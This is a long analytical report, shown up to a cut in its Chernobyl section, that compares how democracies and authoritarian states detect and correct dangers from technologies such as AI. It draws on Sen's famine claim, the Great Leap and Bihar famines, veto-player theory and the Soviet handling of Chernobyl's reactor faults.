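# Error Correction versus Decisiveness: How Democracies and Authoritarian States Handle Dangerous Technologies

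## The two claims and where they come from

Nuclear reactors, laboratory pathogens and flight-control software can each kill many people when something goes wrong, and some researchers fear the same of the most capable AI systems. Every government that has such a technology must spot its dangers, write rules for it and enforce them. Political writers disagree about which kind of government does this better. One camp favours democracies, where rulers can lose office in competitive elections and the press can publish against them. It argues that democracies are better at error correction, which means finding out that a policy or technology is doing harm, making it known, and changing course. The other camp argues that authoritarian states, whose rulers face no competitive elections and can suppress reporting, are more decisive, meaning that they can adopt a policy quickly and enforce it.

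The dispute is older than AI. In his work on famine, the economist Amartya Sen made a famous version of the first claim. Rivalry between the United States and China has since turned the dispute into an argument about how fast to build AI and how tightly to regulate it.

### Error correction, from Popper to the AI race

The philosopher Karl Popper published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1945 as part of what he called his "war effort" against totalitarianism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. His test for democracy, given in the book's nineteenth chapter, was whether the ruled can dismiss the government without bloodshed. Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) quotes the chapter at length. In *From the archives* (1988), an essay that The Economist has since republished, Popper explained that his test replaces the question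 of who should rule, which political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked, with the question of how to build a state that can get rid of bad rulers without violence.

Popper's claim is modest. He thought that voters who have lived through a government's time in office have some qualification to judge it, and that election day should be the day they do so. He declined to say even that majorities are usually right. His mechanism removes people from office but does not detect technological dangers such as a faulty valve or a leaking laboratory, and voters use it to judge harm they have already felt.

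The historian Yuval Noah Harari widened the idea in *Nexus* (2024), where he writes of "self-correcting mechanisms", the ways an institution finds and admits its own errors. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises his view that science mostly has them and religion often lacks them, and that the same difference separates democracy from totalitarianism. Part of his reason is that a totalitarian system sends all information to the centre, which cannot cope with the volume, so costly mistakes go uncorrected. Elections alone do not ensure self-correction. Wink (2025), in reading notes on the book, records Harari's observation that Vladimir Putin holds elections too.

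Harari (2018) had already warned in The Atlantic that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. If a dictatorship's weakness is overload at the centre, a machine that processes more information relieves it. The machine would help less with officials who send false reports upward, and the best-known application of the argument to AI depends on this second weakness.

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, opened with Chernobyl and argued that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. In their account, Chinese officials suppress bad news because reporting it puts their careers at risk. The public therefore never learns how badly past disasters went, a condition they call "disaster amnesia", and does not demand safety. Businesses that face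 little accountability take chances, and when something does go wrong, the habit of concealment turns an accident into a catastrophe.

Drexel and Kelley cite an Ipsos survey published in 2022, in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. The survey cannot show that censorship caused this gap, and they mention another cause themselves, China's rise from poverty during decades of rapid technical progress. Their historical evidence of concealment is stronger. They write that the blood trade of the 1990s infected at least one million people with HIV, that local officials hid this for years, and that the government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. China then spent $850 million on public health mechanisms meant to prevent a repeat, but by their account it responded similarly to Covid-19.

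The list is flawed as evidence for a comparison because it contains authoritarian disasters and hardly any democratic ones. Drexel and Kelley concede that the United States runs a high risk of damaging AI failures, and they urge American companies and the government to strengthen their safety work. Their think tank, CNAS, still concluded in a 2024 report that the outsized likelihood of an AI catastrophe originating in China was perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risks it surveyed.

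Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state who directs Stanford's Hoover Institution, drew a different policy from the same mechanism. In the week of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, she said a democracy had to win the AI race because China would hide its failures as it had with Covid, according to Fox News' *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*. On a podcast, Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies*, she said that there will be mistakes and that she would rather have them happen in a democracy, where congressional hearings and investigative reporting will follow. This is one of her reasons for favouring light regulation.

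The last step of Rice's argument is weak. Hearings and reporters expose mistakes after they are made, and a country that moves faster under lighter rules may well make more of them. An American lead also wouldn't prevent mistakes in China, whose laboratories would keep working in second place. Drexel and Kelley point out how easily others can steal, copy or modify advanced models and strip out their safety features. If they are right, an American lead could even be a source of danger. Rice's conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that the leader gets to set the rules for everyone else.

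Critics have attacked this use of the argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley's article among works that use talk of an arms race with China to justify abandoning long-established risk thresholds. The charge fits Rice's version better than theirs, given what Drexel and Kelley ask of American companies. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on a House committee hearing on AI, complains more broadly that most of the discussion assumed "democracy versus authoritarianism" was what mattered, without offering a model of how the difference works.

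### Decisiveness and resoluteness

The case for decisiveness is more a general observation about government than one thinker's doctrine. A government that does not have to satisfy voters, courts or an opposition can make a rule without it stalling in committee, in court, under lobbying or when an election removes its sponsors. It can also punish a firm that ignores the rule without worrying that the firm will fund a rival party. In AI, the observation is usually about China, whose early rules Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has traced. Drexel and Kelley anticipate it as an objection and reply that much of China's AI legislation serves to keep companies subservient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime.

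Political scientists have proposed a mechanism for the claim, though they developed it mainly to compare democracies. In *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy*, Haggard and McCubbins define a veto player as a person, group or faction whose office allows it to reject a change to existing policy. The number of veto players ranges from one in a pure dictatorship to everyone under a unanimity rule. Simply counting them can mislead, because two bodies that want the same thing act as one. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins therefore use the "effective number of vetoes", which depends on both how many actors can block a change and how far their interests conflict.

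As that number rises, a state loses decisiveness, which Cox and McCubbins define as the ability to make policy decisions, and gains resoluteness, the ability to commit to the decisions it has made. The two trade off because the obstacles that make it hard for a state to adopt new rules also make it hard to reverse existing ones.

Democracies differ widely in how power and purpose are divided. Haggard and McCubbins class the United Kingdom as unified in both and the United States as divided in both, so a British government with a solid majority may be able to act about as fast as people imagine an autocracy can. A state's ability to decide is also separate from its ability to enforce. The abstract of Cox and McCubbins's chapter, *Political Structure and Economic Policy* (2000), lists decisiveness and the administrative capacity to carry decisions out as two characteristics of a state that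 reliably provides public goods. The everyday claim that authoritarian states are decisive treats the two as one, but a ruler can ban a practice quickly and still lack the inspectors to enforce the ban.

Whether resoluteness is a virtue depends on the policy. It can protect a justified ban on a dangerous kind of experiment from later lobbying and changes of leader, but it can also keep reactors running after a government has licensed an unsafe design. Scholars have therefore valued both resoluteness and the ability to change course. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes one line of research that emphasises the value of stability and the dangers of a government's power to change policy, and another, on economic stabilisation and reform, that emphasises the dangers of governments being unable to adjust.

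The theory also predicts that a state with few vetoes will drop a bad policy as easily as it adopted it, but authoritarian states have not always done so. China kept its one-child policy from 1979 until 2015, when it moved to a limit of two. Drexel and Kelley attribute forced abortions, infanticide and a surplus of roughly 33 million males to the policy. Having few vetoes made it possible to change the policy at any time in those 36 years, but it gave nobody a reason to do so and did not make the people with that power aware of the harm.

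Cox and McCubbins describe a further problem with many vetoes. Each holder can demand something in return for consent, so policy comes to include favours for particular interests. A safety law that needs many approvals may pass late and with exemptions for the firms it was meant to restrain.

### Four links, each of which can break

For a government to correct an error, someone has to notice the harm and be able to say so, the rulers have to have a reason to care, and the policy has to be open to change. A democracy has institutions that help at each step, but success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

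People fail to notice a harm when it is slow or new, or when one organisation holds the evidence. A free press does not help much with facts that only a company's engineers know. Rice observes that private firms now lead AI development and that universities have trouble keeping up, which leaves fewer outsiders able to check the firms' work.

In the Chinese blood scandal, people noticed the problem and regularly reported it early on, but local officials suppressed the reports, according to Drexel and Kelley. Kelley told Joe Webster, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely manage to raise public awareness, so speaking out is very risky and achieves little. Democracies can also silence people, by classifying the facts or through contracts that forbid employees to talk.

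Rulers may know about a mistake and still feel no pressure to correct it. Popper argued that this happens in democracies with proportional representation. Coalition governments spread responsibility so thinly that no party feels condemned on election day, and a party that voters have punished can stay in power with the help of a small partner. Whether or not two-party systems are better, as he believed, an election punishes mistakes only when voters can tell who made them. Authoritarian rulers also care what the public thinks, or they would not need to censor, but their concern pushes them to conceal mistakes. Drexel and Kelley write that many of the officials who hid the blood scandal were promoted, even after the effects of the suppression were known.

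Even when an error is exposed and the public is angry, the government may not correct it. China's toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011 all caused public outcry. The government punished scapegoats and announced reforms that, in Drexel and Kelley's judgment, did little for public safety. That judgment is hard to check because they give no accident rates from before and after the reforms. In a democracy, correction can fail at the same step through gridlock, when one of several veto players blocks action despite press coverage and public anger.

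### What eight cases can measure

Eight cases put the two claims to work: famine in India and China, nuclear accidents, biological weapons programmes, two air disasters and their aftermath, Covid-19, China's AI rules, the AI rules of the European Union and the United States, and the AI agent incidents of 2026. Four intervals make them comparable. Each runs from the point at which the danger arose, as nearly as the records fix it:

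- the time until someone inside the government, company or laboratory knew of the danger;
- the time until the public was told;
- the time until the government acted;
- the time until the government revised the rule or policy behind the harm.

If the error-correction claim holds, democracies should be quicker to inform the public and quicker to revise. If the decisiveness claim holds, authoritarian governments should act sooner once they know. Both could be true. The intervals roughly follow the four links, but the date of an action doesn't show whether the action was any good. For example, a government that seals off the wrong district within a day has a short interval even though it hasn't corrected the problem.

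Social scientists have long objected that case studies offer more possible causes than observations, so any pattern fits several explanations. Haggard and McCubbins accept this difficulty but argue that a case can still test a theory if the researcher states the prediction beforehand, measures the important variables reliably and picks a case that meets the theory's conditions. Strict claims are easy to test on those terms. One democracy that hid a disaster for years refutes the claim that democracies always expose their mistakes, and one authoritarian government that was slow to act refutes the claim that such governments always act fast. Most people who hold either view mean a tendency, though, and this report's eight cases, chosen for their prominence, cannot measure a tendency. They can show which link in the causal chain failed and whether it failed for a reason related to the type of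 regime.

Differences between democracies and authoritarian states may often have causes other than the type of government. Rich countries tend to be democracies, and they also have more laboratories, hospitals and inspectors to notice harm. State capacity also varies separately from wealth and type of government. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes China as a strong state with a reasonably competent bureaucracy that broadly followed the development path of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, which have not all had the same kind of government. If China enforces a rule well, the cause may be its bureaucracy, even if observers credit its lack of elections. Haggard and McCubbins's volume reduces this problem by studying Argentina, Chile, Taiwan and Poland under both authoritarian and newly democratic rule, which holds much about each country constant. Few of the eight cases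 allow such a clean comparison.

The record is also biased. Historians can date a cover-up only if it eventually failed, so the most successful concealments are missing, which makes the governments best able to conceal look better than they were. Disasters that a quick and firm government prevented are missing too, because nothing happened to report, so the record understates the benefits of decisiveness where it was real.

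## Famine in India and China

Of the eight cases, famine allows the closest comparison between two countries. In the early 1950s India and China were both poor and mostly rural, with life expectancy at birth not much above 40 years. India had become a democracy with an independent press, and China a one-party state. Sen based his claim on the contrast between China's famine of 1958 to 1962, probably the deadliest in history, and India's record since independence in 1947, which includes no famine on that scale.

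### Sen's claim and its two mechanisms

Sen made the comparison in December 1982, in an essay for The New York Review of Books, soon after demographers began estimating the number of Chinese dead. In India, he wrote, even a fraction of that toll would have caused a storm in the newspapers and turmoil in parliament, and the government would almost certainly have had to resign. In China, the extent of the disaster stayed hidden for nearly twenty years.

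Sen (1987), in *Food and Freedom*, traced Indian famine relief to the Famine Codes of the 1880s, in which British administrators set out what officials had to do once they declared a famine. Independent India kept the basic method. The government offers paid work to people who have lost their crops or jobs, so they can buy food, and releases grain from public stocks. According to figures compiled by the economist Jean Drèze, the drought-stricken state of Maharashtra had little more than half as much grain per head in 1973 as the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The Sahel had a famine and Maharashtra largely escaped one, although some demographers think people died of hunger there too.

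In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Drèze and Sen listed four famine threats that public intervention had stopped, in Bihar, Maharashtra, West Bengal and Gujarat. Sen later made broader claims. He wrote in *Insurance Against Famine* (1998) that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in a country with a democratic government and a relatively free press, and in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". Critics have since focused on the qualifiers "substantial" and "functioning".

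The claim combines two mechanisms. The press and the opposition inform rulers that people are going hungry, which Sen called "the best early-warning system" a country can have. Elections then give rulers a reason to act. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003) quotes a passage on how democratic governments "have to win elections and face public criticism". In the chain of error correction, the press helps people notice and speak about the harm, and elections make rulers care.

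Elections can have this effect because famine is cheap to stop. Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, reconstructs the calculation from Sen's book. Even a very bad famine threatens perhaps the poorest tenth of a population, whose consumption may amount to only 3 per cent of national income. They starve when their consumption falls below subsistence, well before it reaches zero, so a government could make up the loss with about 1.5 per cent of national income. A government that fails to do so either doesn't know about the hunger or doesn't think preventing it is worth the cost.

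Information without accountability was not enough in Bengal in 1943, when about 3 million people died under British rule. Officials knew of the famine, but the governor, Thomas Rutherford, wrote to colleagues that they had not declared one because the Famine Code would then have obliged them to act. Soldiers ruled Nigeria in 1973 and 1974, but its newspapers were fairly free, and *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) credits the press with a crucial part in getting help to the drought-stricken north. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press when famine struck its south between 1986 and 1989, but southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly and the press largely ignored them.

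### The Great Leap famine

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China and multiply its farm output within a few years, partly by merging peasant households into huge communes. Under pressure to show results, local officials falsely reported record harvests. The state based its share of the grain on these reports and left the villages the rest. According to Sen, as the famine neared its peak, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they actually did. He blamed the lack of a free press, which left the government believing its own propaganda and the rosy reports of local party officials.

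That explains only part of what happened, because one of Mao's colleagues did warn him. At a party conference at Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao denounced him in front of the other leaders, dismissed him and began a nationwide campaign against "right-leaning" officials. Anyone who might have reported hunger now had a strong reason to report plenty, and the famine was at its worst in 1960, after the warning. A free press could have published Peng's criticism, but the public would have had no election in which to act on it. The failures of information and accountability made each other worse, because Mao could punish critics without losing office and soon stopped hearing from them.

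False reports do not by themselves explain where people died. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that rural death rates were higher where food production per head was higher, but only in the famine years. They also found that rural areas kept enough food on average that a severe famine could have happened only if the food was very unevenly distributed. An earlier version of the paper put food production in 1959 at almost three times what the population needed to survive.

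They attribute the pattern to how the state collected grain. Procurement was progressive, meaning the state took a larger share of the expected harvest from more productive regions. It was also inflexible, because the state couldn't adjust the amount when the actual harvest fell below the forecast.

An invented example shows how these two features together can starve people on better farmland. Suppose each person needs 150 kilograms of grain a year, and two villages of equal size expect to harvest 400 and 250 kilograms per person. The state plans to take 180 from the first and 30 from the second, leaving both with 220. Both harvests then fall short by a fifth, to 320 and 200, but the state still collects the planned amounts. The more productive village is left with 140 kilograms per person and goes hungry, while the poorer one has 170, which is enough. The average is 155 kilograms, which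 would have fed everyone.

The government over-reported grain production during the Leap, a weakness in the data that Meng and colleagues acknowledge and try to address. If officials exaggerated most where starvation was worst, high reported output would be correlated with high mortality even if procurement played no part in the deaths.

If the explanation holds, censorship was not the only cause. The 2010 version of the paper describes a centrally planned economy whose government cannot easily collect and respond to new information. Most authoritarian governments do not plan their harvests this way, so part of the failure was due to central planning rather than the absence of elections. The famine also shows how decisiveness can do harm. The Chinese state was strong enough to collect grain from villages that had none to spare, and a weaker state might have taken less.

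The leadership eventually changed course. In November 1960 it told local officials to let households farm private plots again, and in 1961 it cut procurement and began to import grain. Mao himself later complained that officials at the top were working from one-sided material. "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below", he said, in a speech that Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes. By democracy he meant that ideas should come up from the masses to the party, which would still rule alone.

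Nobody kept a reliable count of the dead, so researchers estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier years. In 1982 Sen cited estimates of 16.5 million and about 23 million. By 1987 he was using 29.5 million. Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 to 45 million.

### Bihar, 1966 to 1967

The critics' main counter-example is the Indian state of Bihar. Drought cut food production in all 17 of its districts in 1966. Nine produced less than half their normal output, and five of those produced less than 30 per cent. The Indian government and many later writers considered this a famine averted.

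Drèze, Sen's co-author, re-examined the crisis in *Famine Prevention in India* and found "precious little evidence" to justify the self-congratulation. One survey that Myhrvold-Hanssen cites found that daily intake had fallen from 2,200 calories a head to nearly 1,200 within a year. A more cautious survey put it at 1,450 in the worst-hit areas, where labourers were getting 1,210 calories a day and farmers with land 1,840.

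The number of deaths is harder to establish. Registered deaths, which Drèze considered the least unreliable source, show one extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967, or about 50,000 and 175,000 deaths in Bihar's population of about 50 million. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna thought these records too poor to show whether the crisis killed people on a large scale. They trusted the figures for infants more, and infant death rates rose most in the districts with the worst drought.

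*Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) recounts the government's response to the crisis in Bihar, drawing on a study by Paul Brass. Congress governed both in Delhi and in Bihar, but the central government thought the state's leaders incompetent and at first refused to accept that the crisis was severe. The state government would not declare a famine before an election, which it lost. Its successor declared a famine on 20 April 1967. Bihar received about 2.5 million tonnes of grain, roughly half of what it had asked for. Most of the grain was American aid.

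India prohibited traders from moving grain between states. In August 1967, rice cost 288 rupees a quintal (100 kilograms) in Bihar and less than 90 in Punjab. Newspapers covered the crisis heavily but, by Myhrvold-Hanssen's account, did not see through the official explanation, which blamed the drought alone.

Bihar's election both delayed the famine response and helped bring it about. Ministers facing the voters had a reason to deny the famine, and they did so for months. The voters then passed Popper's test by removing the government peacefully. The new ministers had no reason to deny the famine, since they could blame the old government.

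Even if one accepts the critics' figures, the death toll in Bihar was far smaller than in China. Bihar lost about 4.5 people per thousand over two years. China had roughly 650 million people, so 29.5 million deaths would be about 45 per thousand, ten times Bihar's rate, across a whole country.

The delays in China and India also differed. In China someone inside the government knew of the danger by July 1959, less than a year after the inflated harvest of 1958. The government acted after about two years and revised its grain procurement after nearly three, and the public learned the extent of the famine after about twenty. In Bihar newspapers were writing about the crisis within months, and the official declaration came about half a year after the crops failed. India was at first no faster than China at correcting its policy, since the ban on interstate trade was still keeping prices different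 across states in August 1967.

### Testing the claim across states and countries

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested the claim in 2002 by comparing Indian states, which share a constitution but differ in newspaper circulation and in how strongly elections hold governments to account. When crops failed or floods struck, state governments increased food distribution and disaster relief more where newspaper circulation was higher and where they were more accountable to voters.

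This design rules out many of the differences that confuse comparisons between whole countries, and the results support both of Sen's mechanisms. But the study measures relief, not lives saved. Newspaper readers are also literate, and literate people may be better at getting help from officials in other ways. Every state in the study had elections, so it cannot show what would happen without them.

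Plümper and Neumayer examine who pays for famine relief. When a government buys grain at home, prices rise for everyone else. Imports hurt farmers in a protected market, and public works require taxes or debt. A government that wants to stay in power will weigh the support it would lose by letting people starve against the support it would lose by making others pay. If few people are hungry, or they live in a region fighting the government in a civil war, doing nothing can be the better political choice, even for an elected government.

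Plümper and Neumayer argue that democracies and autocracies differ mainly in the kind of help they give. An autocrat can keep power by compensating the few members of the elite whom the famine hurts. A government that depends on many votes has to provide relief that reaches everyone affected. Foreign food aid makes it easier for both to provide relief, because foreigners pay for it, but an autocrat is more likely to divert it. They give the example of North Korea in the 1990s, where officials and the army got food aid while the state cut off whole regions.

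They tested this on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000, using a database of disasters. Famines killed people in 35 cases, nine of them in democracies. The average death toll was about 43,000 in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democracies, so democracies had nearly a proportionate share of deadly famines, and the raw figures differ mainly in the size of the death tolls. That difference depends on a few disasters. The 1988 famine in Sudan, which the data class as a democracy, accounts for about two-thirds of all the deaths in democracies, and the 1974 famine in Bangladesh for about 70 per cent of those in autocracies.

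Their statistical model controls for income, population, population density and civil war. One part estimates whether a country is prone to deadly famine, and the other estimates how many people die. In the second part, each additional point on a seven-point scale of political rights is associated with about 54 per cent fewer deaths (the coefficient is −0.768, and e^−0.768 ≈ 0.46).

The result is weaker with another common measure of democracy, and it narrowly loses statistical significance in a simpler version of the model. A firmer finding is that when a large share of the population was affected, food aid reduced deaths far more in democracies, with a coefficient about four times as large as in autocracies. The sample omits the two famines that would have counted most against autocracies, because it begins after the Great Leap and lacks data on North Korea.

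A third kind of test is the close study of particular democracies where people starved. In *Democracy and Famine*, Rubin studies Bihar, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and also compares countries statistically. He doubts that democracy and protection from famine are strongly linked, and finds that democratic politics sometimes hindered relief.

Niger's elected president, Mamadou Tandja, told the BBC in August 2005 that his people looked well fed, while aid agencies were appealing for food. Malawi's government had sold the national grain reserve before its famine. Neither government could suppress the news for twenty years, and foreign agencies and journalists reported both crises as they happened. Rubin would replace the general rule with a close look at the politics of each famine. That is reasonable advice for an aid agency, but it doesn't explain why the famines that killed millions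 in the twentieth century happened under governments that voters could not remove.

### Is the claim true by definition?

Sen's defenders can answer most of these counter-examples by saying that the event was not a famine or that the country was not a functioning democracy, but this risks making the claim impossible to refute. Scott Martens summed up the problem in a comment on Daniel's post: if a democracy has a famine, it is by definition not functioning.

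Daniel's main example is Zimbabwe, which Sen listed in *Development as Freedom* among the poor but functioning democracies that had avoided famine. By 1999 Robert Mugabe had ruled for almost two decades, and the government routinely harassed journalists. Daniel thinks Sen could have kept Zimbabwe on the list even after its economy collapsed, because it had no famine in Sen's sense of the word. Many people died of malnutrition and disease, but food aid averted mass starvation in 2002.

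Whether a country counts as having had a famine can depend on how a writer labels events. Daniel names Malawi among the countries that averted famine in 2002 and 2003, while Rubin devotes a chapter to "The Malawi Famine of 2002".

Myhrvold-Hanssen tries to settle whether Bihar had a famine by using criteria from Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981). Sen describes famine there as chiefly a sudden collapse in food consumption, which hits some groups much harder than others. Bihar fits both parts of this description. But Sen does not specify how many people must die, and the Bihar data are weakest on deaths. A defender of Sen can accept every calorie figure and still say that India prevented the deaths that would have made the crisis a famine.

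A fair test of whether democracies prevent famine measures democracy without looking at whether a famine happened, and counts deaths instead of arguing over the word "famine". Plümper and Neumayer did both, using other researchers' democracy scores. By these measures, the claim that famines never occur in democracies is false, because Sudan is a clear exception and Bihar is probably another. A weaker claim still holds, that famines tend to kill fewer people in democracies. It is also more useful because it allows for exceptions and explains them. Democracies fail to prevent famine deaths when the starving have too few votes, or when other voters don't care about them.

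The modest claim allows that some dictatorships prevent famine. Daniel mentions Kenya, which was not a democracy for much of its history but has a very good record on famine. A free press can also raise false alarms. In Senegal, media reports once led the government to believe it faced a famine when it did not, and it had to return the aid it had received. That mistake did much less harm than overlooking a real famine would have.

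### Deaths that made no news

Drèze and Sen saw the comparison as mixed for India because its ordinary death rate was higher than China's. Sen's 1987 lecture puts the death toll of the Chinese famine at 29.5 million and estimates that India's higher death rate caused 3.8 million extra deaths in 1985. India had about 765 million people then, so the gap was about five deaths a year per thousand people. At that rate, the extra deaths in India would exceed the famine's toll roughly every eight years (29.5 / 3.8 = 7.8), as Drèze and Sen wrote in 1989.

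At 3.8 million a year, India's excess deaths would equal China's famine deaths in a little over four years if the famine killed 16.5 million people, and in nearly twelve if it killed 45 million. The 3.8 million figure can't be applied to every year since independence, because mortality in the two countries was level in the early 1950s and the gap grew as China improved. Even so, the problem is not small. In 1985 an Indian child was about three times as likely as a Chinese child to die before the age of five.

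The best evidence for authoritarian government in this comparison is China's rise in life expectancy. Without elections or a free press, China's government raised it from about 40 years to nearly 70 before the economic reforms of 1979, mainly by expanding basic health care and food distribution. India's elected governments fell far behind.

But democracy does not have to mean neglect. Sri Lanka, whose political system was not very different from India's, had a life expectancy of 70 in 1985 against China's 69, with a similar income per head. The Indian state of Kerala, which had much higher literacy than the rest of the country and unusually good social services, came close to these figures. Indian elections allowed better policies but did not force most state governments to adopt them.

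Sen argued in 1982 that ordinary hunger, unlike famine, can happen quietly. At least a third of India's rural population was undernourished, but they had too little money to cause a run on the market, and they did not die all at once. "Persistent orderly hunger does not upset the system", he wrote. He also blamed an elite, far wider than the rich, that would not tolerate a famine but gave chronic hunger a low priority. Newspapers report what is new, and when the same share of children dies this year as last year, there is no event to report and no particular minister to blame.

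Authoritarian rule did not protect China from slow harm either. After 1979 the government withdrew much of the country's effective communal health care. The number of barefoot doctors, village health workers with basic training, fell from 1.56 million in 1975 to 1.25 million in 1984, and by official figures the rural death rate was 20 per cent higher in 1983 than in 1979. Sen cautioned that nobody had yet proved a causal link.

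In *Amartya Sen on China and India* (2013), Sen says that China's correction of what he calls the error of marketising health insurance was not fully under way until 2004, a quarter of a century later. Coverage then rose to nearly everyone. He grants that an authoritarian system can act quickly if its leaders are intelligent and humane, though nothing guarantees that they will be, and that a democracy is slower because it has to convince people. India acted faster on famine because people associated it with British rule, and it became a political issue at once. Chronic undernourishment kills more people over time, but it has no clear starting date, and newspapers and elections have done much less to correct it than to prevent famine.

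## Chernobyl and three nuclear accidents in democracies

A reactor accident, unlike chronic hunger, happens on a particular day, but the faults behind it may be much older. On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded. Soviet engineers had already found both of the design faults that made the explosion possible. Writers on authoritarian secrecy, including Drexel and Kelley, often cite the accident. Britain, the United States and Japan, all democracies, have also had serious reactor accidents, and people there withheld information that others needed.

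### Steam and graphite

Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which water ran through 1,680 vertical tubes in a large block of graphite and boiled to make steam for the turbines. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them better at splitting uranium, while the water absorbed some of them. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so when the water boiled, the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled more water. In most water-cooled reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it slows the reaction, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* explains.

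Engineers measure reactivity, the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or die out, in units of β, the small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Above 1β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply many times within seconds. The RBMK's designers calculated that if all the cooling water turned to steam, reactivity would rise to about 2β and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 showed reactivity reaching about 5β, enough for power to surge out of control. These figures come from the 1991 report of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, an annex to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The commission blamed the high values on the wish to get more energy out of each load of fuel.

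The other fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Most of them had graphite hanging below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when operators raised the rod. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core above 1.25 metres of water. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. Fully lowering a rod took 18 seconds.

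This effect depended on the safety margin, which operators counted as the equivalent number of rods still in the core. With a margin of about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown sharply reduced reactivity from the start. With 15, it reduced reactivity by less than 1β in the first six seconds. With 7, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds. Soviet engineers worked out these numbers only after the accident.

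### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

The first RBMK, near Leningrad, had an accident on 30 November 1975 that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, though privately they were less sure. In May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific adviser, called for an additional, faster shutdown system, because a sudden loss of cooling water would speed up the reaction. Plants got such a system only after 1986, and operators of the other RBMKs never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

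The operators did get a new rule to shut down the reactor if the margin fell below 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at his plant and others understood the rule as a way to keep power even across the core. Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident and had a strong motive to say so, but the IAEA's experts agreed, finding that the operators did not know a low margin could make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

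Engineers discovered the rod fault by experiment in November and December 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's fourth reactor. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that the effect was extremely dangerous. In February 1984 the design institute wrote to all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit fully raised rods to 150 of the 211. Nobody added the limit to the operating procedures or explained the danger to the control-room staff. Shteynberg's commission also thought the proposed limit was poor, since it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

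Fear of reporting bad news, which Drexel and Kelley emphasise, explains only part of this. The engineers did report their findings in writing to other institutes and plants. According to the IAEA, there was a widespread belief that the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never occur. The commission added that the designers had outdated computers and had never calculated how the reactor would behave below half power. They knew about the fault but not how serious it was, and nobody was responsible for making them find out.

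A regulator should have done that job, but until 1984 the Soviet nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that had developed the reactor, and afterwards it still belonged to the state apparatus that built plants and generated electricity. The Soviet state was thus a promoter-regulator, meaning it both backed a technology and was supposed to police it. The design of Chernobyl's fourth reactor violated at least nine articles of the safety regulations in force when the government approved it. The rules required the designers to list these violations, but they did not, and every authority that had to sign the documents did so. Because the violations were not officially recorded, nobody developed measures to compensate for them.

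### From the explosion to May Day

The safety test on the night of 25 April was meant to find out whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply stopped could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The reactor had gone into service in December 1983 without passing this test, and three earlier attempts at the plant had not settled the question. The plan called for a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts. Power fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it but reached only 200. At 01:23 on 26 April someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, for a reason investigators never established, and power surged. Soviet experts calculated that it reached 100 times the normal level within four seconds.

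False information then travelled up the hierarchy. The first official report to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, said that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., that the core was being cooled and that no evacuation was needed, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of declassified documents. Later that morning the plant's director, Viktor Brukhanov, signed an accident report that greatly understated the radiation levels, as the Wilson Center recounts. Yet a Soviet journalist, Vladimir Gubarev, told the party's Central Committee in a secret letter that the radiation in Pripyat, the town beside the plant, had been evident within an hour. He wrote that the local authorities were paralysed without orders from Moscow.

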